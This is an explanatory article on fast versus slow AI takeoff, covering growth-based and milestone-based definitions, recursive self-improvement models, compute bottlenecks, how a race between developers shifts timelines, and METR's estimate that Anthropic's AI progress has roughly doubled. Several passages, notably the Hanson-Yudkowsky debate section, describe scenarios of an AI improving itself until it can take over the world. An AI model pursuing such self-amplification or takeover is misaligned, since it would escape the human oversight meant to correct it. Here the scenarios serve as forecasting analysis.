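# Fast and slow AI takeoff, and how a race between developers affects which one occurs

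## What do fast takeoff, slow takeoff and an AI race mean?

AI takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. Human-level AI can do the work of human experts, especially AI research, about as well as they can. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody knows how long the transition would last, and proposed scenarios range from hours to decades. Several companies are competing to build such systems, while their governments watch each other. It is not known whether this competition would make takeoff shorter or longer.

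Much of the confusion comes from mixing up timelines and takeoff intervals. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, while a takeoff interval is the calendar time between two milestones. Someone who predicts human-level AI by 2030 has given a timeline but has not yet said how long takeoff will last. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, makes the same distinction. Its model forecasts the time until an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher exists, but does not cover takeoff, the period from that researcher to superintelligence and beyond.

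People can agree on when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) will arrive but disagree widely about how quickly it will transform the world afterwards. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe now expect AGI very soon, but think it will then take a very long time to transform the physical world.

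### Three yardsticks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, his fast takeoff takes minutes to days, his moderate takeoff months or years, and his slow takeoff decades or centuries. These categories leave out takeoffs that last weeks. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but didn't rule out a slow one.

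The labels never became standard, so "fast takeoff" is not very informative unless the writer gives a length of time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used "fast" for months, weeks or days and "slow" for years or decades. Bostrom would call both a six-month and a three-year takeoff moderate, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the first fast and the second slow.

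In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, proposed a test that avoids the words "human-level" and "superintelligent". A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The four years have to end before the one year begins, since an economy that doubles in one year has also doubled over any four years containing it. Even a slow takeoff would involve fast growth, because doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, several times the present rate.

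Daniel Kokotajlo, for the research group AI Impacts, applied the test to history by looking for periods in which world output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before within four times as many years. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but the records for that period are sparse. The industrial revolution did not qualify, so it was a slow takeoff by Christiano's standard.

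A takeoff can count as slow and still be alarming to live through. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a hypothetical economy where AI output triples every year and adds to human output. The table shows this case with human output fixed at 1.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
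| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Total output nearly doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little ordinary growth in human output makes up the rest. It then doubles again in year 5. This counts as a slow takeoff under the test, even though annual growth rose from 2 percent to 100 percent in four years. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only half of human output. The economy would have grown by about half by then, rather than doubling, so the takeoff would count as fast. Whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast can therefore depend on whether AI output triples or quadruples each year.

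The third approach is to measure the time between two capability milestones. The milestones in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) include the automated coder (an AI that fully automates coding) and superintelligence. Forecasters also use intermediate milestones, such as the superhuman AI researcher, which can fully automate AI research, and "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which can do all digital tasks.

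The length of a takeoff depends on the endpoints chosen. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate 100 percent. He estimated that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI following within a year, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. If takeoff instead means the time from human-level to significantly superhuman AI, the same forecast gives a year or less.

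Even people who follow this subject closely use the terms inconsistently. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, insists that careful people say which milestone they mean, but in the same post uses "superintelligence" for AI that can fully automate AI research, which METR treats as the start of takeoff. Forecasts of a single milestone also depend heavily on their assumptions. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, cites the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027 for top-expert-dominating AI. His own variant of its model, in which AI improves more slowly at the kinds of research judgment that are hard to check, gives February 2029. Both dates are timelines for one milestone, so neither alone gives the length of time between two milestones.

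Cotra finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" too vague to define takeoff and prefers to define it by progress in physical technology. If AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in batteries, materials, robotics, spacecraft and similar fields in 2028, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields make per calendar year? This is a good question for anyone who says takeoff will be slow. For a race, though, capability milestones are probably the most useful measure, because a developer's position against its rivals depends on what its AI can do, and that might change well before factories or world output do.

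### Steep is not the same as sudden

Speed is how long the takeoff lasts. Continuity is whether AI advances through many small improvements or in a jump. A takeoff can be continuous and still fast. The essay on Davidson compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. A takeoff could also be discontinuous and slow, at least in theory, if one surprising discovery produced human-level AI overnight and progress from there crawled for twenty years.

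Christiano's "slow takeoff" is mostly a claim about the period before growth is fastest, when weaker AI has larger effects earlier than it would in a fast takeoff. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a write-up of his 2021 exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the slow or "soft" story as a continuous rise in investment and capability. By the time AGI arrives, AI has already had a major impact on society and output has been growing extremely fast for several years. In the "hard" story, AGI arrives abruptly, as a phase change. Under slow takeoff, as the table above shows, the economy has already doubled before its first one-year doubling begins. In a sudden takeoff, the last year before the explosion could look nearly normal.

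"Earlier" here means earlier relative to superintelligence, with the date of superintelligence held fixed. A slow takeoff does not necessarily begin sooner from today or end later, though the word "slow" suggests a later end to almost everyone who hears it. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues against the term because outsiders will predictably hear "a long way off". The complaint is fair, since Christiano, who defended the slow side in 2021, said in November 2026 that there was a reasonable chance of AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year, as thezvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

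### The debate of 2008

The two camps go back to an argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts and a transcript of a live rematch in 2011. "Foom" was the nickname for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly. In Yudkowsky's scenario, as Haggstrom (2013) retells it, an AI better than humans at building AIs builds a smarter one, which builds a smarter one still, and so on until, within weeks or even hours, the result is able to take over the world. According to Econlib, which conditionally agrees with him, Hanson expected any superintelligence to come gradually and from many places at once, without a dramatic advantage for whoever moved first. He doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. He also asked why earlier tools for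 making better tools had not led to runaway improvement, and pointed to the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's ambitious plan for a self-improving set of such tools. The debate bears on racing because Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one project or many would end up in front, as well as about speed.

### What the racers think they win

A race is a rivalry in which each developer or state gains by being ahead and so is under pressure to move faster than it would alone. This pressure arises when being first is worth much more than being second. Competition does not always create it. For example, two firms selling similar chatbots can compete on price for years without either one hurrying its research.

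Firms race partly for customers, revenue, investors, and researchers who want to work at the frontier. A firm whose AI is best at AI research can also use it to develop the next model, and so may hope that being ahead will keep it ahead. States want economic growth and military power, and in the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which is superiority large enough to impose one's will on all rivals. Much of the motive for both is defensive, and a firm or state may join a race only because it thinks staying out is risky. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes a lecture in which Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover, then added that not using these systems while other companies and nations use them also carries risks.

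How developers race depends on what they believe about takeoff. If Hanson was right, the runner-up still gets a large share of the gains. If Yudkowsky was right, the runner-up may get nothing, and the winner may not benefit either, because the AI itself could take over.

A lead is how far ahead of its nearest competitor a developer is, in calendar time. If one laboratory reaches a capability in March and the next reaches it in September, the first has a six-month lead. That would cover all of a five-month takeoff but only a sixth of a three-year one. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to give competitors time to catch up. A developer can also lose its lead through theft. In thezvi's account, Christiano expects that if laboratories keep racing without better security, China will steal a superintelligence's weights, the files that hold everything the model has learned.

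### Two dates

To learn how a race affects takeoff, we would have to compare the same world with and without the race. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison in fiction, with a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending that start from roughly the same premises. A simpler example, with invented dates, shows what to look for.

| | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Takeoff interval |
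|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 2035 | 2037 | 2 years |
| Race, sooner but slower | 2029 | 2032 | 3 years |
| Race, sooner and faster | 2029 | mid-2029 | about 6 months |

In both racing worlds human-level AI comes six years early. In the middle row superintelligence comes only five years early, so the takeoff is a year longer than it would have been. In the bottom row superintelligence comes about seven and a half years early, and the takeoff shrinks by a year and a half. If rivalry moved both dates by six years, everything would happen sooner and the takeoff would last exactly as long as before. The question is therefore which of the two dates rivalry moves more. (All three intervals are "moderate" in Bostrom's scheme, which is a good reason to count months.)

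It is unclear whether "sooner but slower" is the good outcome. Counted from the start of 2027, the world without a race has ten years before superintelligence, and the world in the middle row has five. But years during the takeoff may be worth more than years before it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that early safety research is near-sighted because nobody yet knows what form the AI will take. Researchers working during a slow takeoff would know much more about the system they were trying to make safe, which could make their work several times more valuable. The wider public would also be paying attention by then, which might multiply the total amount of work by hundreds. These are guesses, and researchers might not be free to use the time if developers were racing during a long takeoff. Still, reasonable people could disagree about whether to give up some years of early warning for one more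 year of takeoff.

Rivalry could shift the two dates through several channels, and they do not all push the same way:

- early investment: developers who fear coming second buy chips and hire researchers sooner, which brings human-level AI forward and may use up easy gains that would otherwise have fed the takeoff
- the division of resources, since rivals split a limited supply of chips and talent and keep their discoveries from one another
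- caution, if a developer with a competitor close behind skips tests or pauses that would have lengthened the interval
- leads, because a developer a year ahead can afford to wait and one three weeks ahead probably can't
- expectations: the faster people think takeoff will be, the more they may feel they have to hurry before it starts

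## What determines how long the step from human-level to superhuman AI takes?

Most recent models of takeoff start with a feedback loop in which AI does AI research, which produces better AI, which then does more research. The models differ on how strong this loop is and what might limit it.

### How the loop works

Suppose a developer trains a model that can do its researchers' jobs about as well as they can. The developer runs many copies of that model on the chips it already owns, and the copies come up with ideas, write code and run experiments. Some of the ideas work, so the developer's software needs less computation to do the same work. The developer can then run more copies, or better ones, without buying more chips, and these copies start the next round of research. If the rounds keep getting faster, people in the field call the process a software intelligence explosion.

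The feedback loop is weak while humans do nearly all the research, because the number of researchers grows slowly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that global research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and improvements made after the main training run may add another factor of three. While AI does only a small share of the research, this growth hardly affects total research effort. Once AI's share is comparable to the human share, the total starts growing at roughly AI's rate.

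A machine that can design better machines won't necessarily make progress explode. Each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, and in that case the machine could keep designing better machines at a slower and slower pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore disputes the certainty of the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that if a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

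### The loop as an equation

Economists use a simple equation to weigh the growing workforce against the growing difficulty. It comes from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

- A is software efficiency. When A doubles, a developer needs half as much compute to reach the same capability.
- E is research effort, human or AI.
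- λ (lambda) measures how well effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times the progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 24 percent for the same effort.
- c covers everything else that makes researchers productive.

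The returns to research, r = λ/β, measure how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If r is 1.5 and human effort doubles every ten years, efficiency doubles 1.5 times per decade in the long run. This isn't an explosion, because better software doesn't increase human effort.

On fixed hardware, doubling software efficiency (A) lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers, so AI research effort (E) rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate of efficiency proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up as the software improves. If they are equal, efficiency grows at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, growth slows but never stops.

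The assumption that E rises exactly in step with A is generous. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying the strengths of its links. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency produced only 0.5 percent more useful research effort, a λ of 0.6 would count as only 0.3, and a β of 0.4 would be enough to make the loop fizzle out.

Counting copies also misses how a better AI differs from more copies of the same one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology, which gets more AI research out of each unit of compute and also reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The model treats research tasks as complements, meaning each needs the others, so a few tasks left for humans could hold up a very large AI workforce. This would matter most near the start of takeoff, when AI can do almost all of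 the research.

### A worked example

Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4, and the first doubling of efficiency after AI takes over the research takes three months. That would already be quick, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of training a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about one doubling every nine months.

Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. Here that is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87. The doublings take 3 months, then 2.6, 2.3, 2.0, 1.7 and so on. The infinite series sums to 3/(1 − 0.87), or about 23 months.

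If β is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. The table shows how long each gain in efficiency would take, including in the borderline case where β equals λ. The first doubling takes three months in every column.

| Total gain in efficiency | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times (5 doublings) | 12 months | 15 months | 20 months |
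| About 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 17 months | 30 months | 5 years |
| About 1 million times (20 doublings) | 22 months | 5 years | 25 years |

Whether r is above or below 1 makes little difference over the first few doublings, although writers on takeoff pay it a lot of attention. Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence. If there are only five, all three columns give a takeoff of between one and two years, and the length of the first doubling matters more than r. If there are twenty, takeoff lasts between two and twenty-five years, depending on r.

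### Why nothing becomes infinite

Taken literally, the r = 1.5 column reaches infinite efficiency after 23 months, but only because λ and β are held constant however far the software improves. Real software needs some computation to do useful work, so efficiency has a ceiling, and improvements will presumably get harder to find as a developer approaches it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which also models the opposing effects of feedback and difficulty, finds that rising difficulty can end a period of self-amplifying progress. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect growth spurts to be more likely than endless acceleration.

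The other problem is that the equation eventually has efficiency doubling in a week, then a day, then a second, which is less time than experiments and training runs take. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first eight proceed as before and each later one takes a month. Twenty doublings then take about 27 months instead of 22, and efficiency never becomes infinite. The takeoff is still short, so the infinite endpoint is a poor reason to dismiss these models. Ten doublings might be enough to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, even if the growth then died out.

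### Davidson's 2023 model

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, from early 2023, was one of the first to quantify the whole process. It ranks AI systems by effective compute, the computation used to train them, adjusted upwards for better software. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson guessed that AI able to do every job would need between ten times and a billion times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of jobs. His most likely figure was around ten thousand times, or about thirteen doublings.

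The model then estimates how quickly developers would cover that distance. In the model, impressive AI leads investors to pay for more chips, and AI takes over more of the research on both software and hardware. Davidson set ranges for sixteen main parameters and about fifty minor ones, then ran many simulations with values drawn from those ranges.

Davidson gives an example of why the loop might be so fast. Suppose 20,000 good researchers currently double software efficiency every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling, and that a doubling is a hundred times harder by the time human-level AI arrives, which makes it 4 million researcher-years. Training an AI takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that can train human-level AI can also run many copies. In the example, it could run 100 million with a tenth of its training compute. Dividing 4 million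 researcher-years by 100 million copies gives a doubling in about two weeks, though Davidson said roughly one month.

The example uses simple division, which assumes that λ is 1, and the result is very sensitive to that value. Going from 20,000 researchers to 100 million is a 5,000-fold increase, but if λ were 0.6, research would speed up only about 166-fold, and the first doubling would take a little over a year. Unlike the example, the full model includes a penalty for work that can't be done in parallel. Davidson's best guess was that AI would take between one and twelve months to go from human-level to superintelligence, because software was already doubling about once a year and human-level AI would multiply the research effort more than tenfold.

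Astral Codex Ten changed the model's settings to see which changes would remove the explosion. Most only shifted the dates. The explosion disappeared if extra researchers added almost nothing, or if AI labour could hardly replace other inputs. It also disappeared under the model's "conservative" preset, even with both of those settings returned to normal, and Astral Codex Ten found no explanation for this. So the result is fairly robust to changing one assumption, but less so to changing many together.

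Davidson expected a surge of investment to begin around 2034, which already looked much too late when the essay came out. His estimate of the length of takeoff doesn't depend on that date being right, and later models retain much of the structure of his.

### The work at Forethought

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, consider what happens after AI can do AI research. They distinguish explosions by how much of the production process AI has taken over. In a software explosion, AI improves only the software. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips. In a full-stack explosion, it also builds the chips and the factories and machines that make them.

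A software explosion would start fastest because it doesn't require building new hardware. If r were below 1, or fell below it after a few doublings, the other two kinds of explosion would still be possible. Davidson and colleagues expect those to start more gradually but think they could eventually become very fast too. A low r is therefore evidence against a takeoff of a few months, but much weaker evidence against a takeoff happening at all.

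Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, traces much of the disagreement about takeoff speed to whether AI needs to automate only AI research or also the physical side of the industry. On the fast view, automating AI research creates a software feedback loop that is enough to produce vastly superhuman AI within months. On the slow view, progress also accelerates, but the loop depends on physical automation too, so it takes years.

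Evidence on r is thin. Cunningham and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Daniel Eth and Davidson in 2025, which find that ideas in software get harder to find, so progress from a fixed research effort would slow down without the extra feedback loop through AI researchers. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues examined whether the returns are high enough for an explosion once AI does supply the research. They found it possible, but their evidence was mixed and varied across areas of software.

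### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025. The model forecasts when the automated coder will arrive, then simulates what follows. The original version used METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. The 2026 revision adds two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

One of the three methods estimates when an automated coder will arrive from how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding twenty times as fast. On these guesses, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The other two methods give similar dates. The takeoff that follows depends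 on other parts of the model.

One of those parts is research taste, the judgment about which experiments are worth running. AI with better taste makes more progress with the same chips. Eli Lifland, another of the model's authors, estimates that the best human researchers' taste is worth about four times that of the median researcher. The model also uses an estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. He raised both estimates slightly in 2026, which pushes towards a faster takeoff.

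The revised model also includes a bigger change in the opposite direction, which is that a developer has to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely and the typical takeoff somewhat slower. The one-month minimum in the worked example had the same effect.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both expect a faster takeoff than their model predicts, in Lifland's case mainly because it leaves out automation in the wider economy and AI's work on designing and making hardware. Their colleague Brendan Halstead adjusts both ends of the range. In some of his simulations, he caps the time from the automated coder to AI that matches top experts at two, five or ten years, since hardware automation should make very long takeoffs unlikely. He also gives each simulation a 25 percent chance of a six-month minimum, in case real research has delays that the model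 lacks. The need to add these limits by hand suggests that the model's results are much less certain than its precise dates imply.

The forecasts are also conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. AI Futures Project made this condition explicit in 2026. Before then, some of its forecasters had been assuming it and others hadn't thought about it much. The forecasts therefore don't cover cases where a government orders a halt or a company spends six months testing.

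### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

The most serious objection to a short takeoff is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Testing an idea about how to train AI requires training some AI, which uses chips. A developer with 100 million AI researchers and the same chips as before would have far more ideas than it could test, and most of those researchers might be waiting for the results of others' experiments.

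Economists treat this as a question of how easily research labour can replace compute, which they measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more labour can keep making up for a fixed supply of compute for experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour helps less and less without more compute for experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what each case means for the loop, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the amount of hardware stays fixed.

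- If σ is above 1, the condition is the same as before: λ must be larger than β.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's share of the research input. With labour and compute each contributing half, the worked example's 0.6 becomes 0.3. That is less than 0.4, so a loop that would have accelerated slows down instead.
- If σ is below 1, total research effort can't rise past a ceiling set by the compute. The loop can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

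They then tried to measure σ, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Firms responded by using much more compute per employee, which suggests that compute can replace labour. The estimate for σ was 2.58, well within the range where an explosion is possible.

But experiments also got bigger. An experiment large enough to be informative about the best models of 2016 might reveal little about the best models of 2024. So Whitfill and Wu repeated their estimate, counting experiments near the size of the largest current models instead of raw computation. The price of one of these experiments had risen faster than wages. The new estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, a value that would mean extra researchers are no use without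 extra experiments.

It is hard to choose between the two estimates. The second assumes that every firm spent a third as much compute on research as on training every year, a guess based on the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. On the other hand, if the first estimate were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed enormously. There are also only 27 data points, all from firms with human researchers, which makes them weak evidence about a firm with 100 million artificial ones.

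People who expect a fast takeoff reply that better researchers need fewer experiments because they choose more promising ones, design them more carefully, and learn more from small tests. Human researchers already use small models to predict how large ones will behave. Whitfill and Wu note that this skill doesn't affect their conditions if it stays constant, but an AI that kept getting better at it could in effect run more experiments on the same chips. This is probably the main point of disagreement. It is much more plausible that AI would become several times better than people at choosing and interpreting experiments than that it would keep improving without limit, and a several-fold improvement may be enough for a takeoff.

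A bottleneck can also slow the loop a lot without stopping it. In his 2023 model, Davidson used a setting equivalent to a σ of about 0.67, taken from the most similar cases in economics. At that value labour and compute are complements, so research effort has a ceiling. The height of the ceiling depends on how much compute matters at the start. The table uses the worked example again, with λ at 0.6, β at 0.4 and a first doubling of three months.

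| Compute's initial share of the research input | Highest possible research effort | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None (no bottleneck) | No limit | 17 months |
| One fifth | 25 times the starting level | About 3.5 years |
| One half | 4 times the starting level | About 6.5 years |

With a share of one fifth, progress accelerates slightly for two doublings and then slows down, while with a share of one half it slows down from the start. Both cases end with software about a thousand times as efficient as when AI took over the research, though neither is an intelligence explosion. The compute objection makes a takeoff of a few months much less likely, but it is weaker support for expecting one that lasts decades, especially as developers would presumably keep buying chips throughout.

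Other inputs could also run short. Progress may depend on high-quality data, which AI Futures Project doesn't model separately, and Lifland thinks including it would probably make his forecast dates a little later. Cunningham and colleagues also list compute, both for training new models and for running AI researchers. They point out that algorithms have improved while the supply of compute was growing, so nobody has seen how well research goes when the supply is fixed.

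### What a race could change

Competition can change how much effort goes into research and how much hardware a developer has when the loop begins. In the worked example, a developer with twice the chips could run twice as many AI researchers. With λ at 0.6, each doubling would then go about 1.5 times as fast, so the 23-month series would take about 15 months. A race could therefore shorten the takeoff if it leads investors to pay for more chips before human-level AI arrives. Chips that are idle or busy with other work when the loop begins would be part of the overhang, because a developer could quickly switch them to research.

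Competition can also divide those resources among developers. If two rivals split the original chips equally and shared none of their discoveries, each would need about 35 months for the same series. Whether a race speeds up the leading developer therefore depends partly on whether it brings in more new chips than it diverts to competitors.

None of this changes r. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds in its simplest model that raising researchers' basic productivity makes progress faster without affecting whether progress amplifies itself. More money can speed up progress in every column of the first table, but it can't move a developer from one column to another. How fast ideas get harder to find (β) and how far careful thinking can replace experiments are facts about the research problem, so a race doesn't change them. A race could use up some of the easy ideas before takeoff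 starts, so that the loop begins with harder ones, but β would stay the same.

Sharing discoveries is a partial exception, because it changes how many researchers benefit from each one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends the model to several organisations. In this version, the improvements they share can make progress across the whole field self-amplifying, even if no single organisation could achieve that alone. Rivals that keep their discoveries secret could lose this effect.

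Developers can also lengthen the takeoff by pausing. A pause adds a fixed amount of time, while the other quantities multiply the takeoff's length. If a developer stops the loop for three months of testing, superintelligence comes three months later, whether the takeoff would otherwise have lasted one year or ten.

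## Has AI begun to speed up its own development, and by how much?

AI has probably begun to speed up its own development, at least at one company. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the increase. But takeoff had not begun. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The estimate therefore describes the run-up to human-level AI, and its implications for the period afterwards are not obvious.

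### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

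Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own test scores.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on missing evidence. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, and METR considers this far from ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster.

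Anthropic has mixed incentives when it reports how much AI speeds up its research. It was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to report a large speedup. But its safety policy requires stronger security and monitoring once AI has doubled the pace of its progress, which gave it a reason to report a figure slightly below two. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". By Brinsa's account, the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's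 early warning threshold.

### Where the figure of two comes from

Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one score. METR found that the scores of successive Anthropic models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Three unreleased models are important to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that with only the public models, someone could argue for a single jump in early 2026 and no lasting change in pace. The newer models make that argument harder to believe.

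The estimate changes a good deal with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, with the newest internal models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's published figure for its Haiku 5.5 model, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

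The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It is too narrow to represent everything that could be wrong, because it leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is spread. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions METR tried about the spread of difficulty fit the data about equally well. METR's overall judgment, which also draws on the evidence nobody else can see, is a doubling, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Some of the team disagreed with this assessment.

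METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The slow period before October 2025 is a related problem, because a low starting rate makes any later rate look fast by comparison. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that the best score across all developers began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers began building reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so nearly all of it falls after that change. But METR says Anthropic's growth in those years may have been unusually low, in which case part of the doubling could be Anthropic catching up with other developers.

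The index also measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI may be improving more slowly at choosing a research direction or noticing that a result is suspicious, and those skills would matter a lot in a takeoff. The estimate may also be too low, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

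### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic used more compute than the year before, which may still have contributed to progress, but the rate of growth had not increased.

If compute grew at its usual rate, everything else must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Suppose compute growth accounted for half of the old pace, as the growth rates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* roughly imply. With the old pace set at 1, compute and better software each contributed 0.5. If the total is now 1.9 and compute still contributes 0.5, software contributes 1.4, or 2.8 times as much as before. If the total is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, software progress is only 1.6 times as fast as before.

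METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. AI would then supply about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, and without it Anthropic would be progressing around 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the speed-up began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

Part of the argument for this is by elimination. As Rodriguez retells it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but none can explain why it has lasted. This is not very convincing by itself. The change of April 2024 came with a new way of training models, and progress was still faster almost two years later, so a breakthrough can raise the pace for a long time. Hiring can also go on for more than a year, and one Anthropic researcher told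 METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI. METR may have much better reasons for the 80 percent, but Anthropic redacted most of them.

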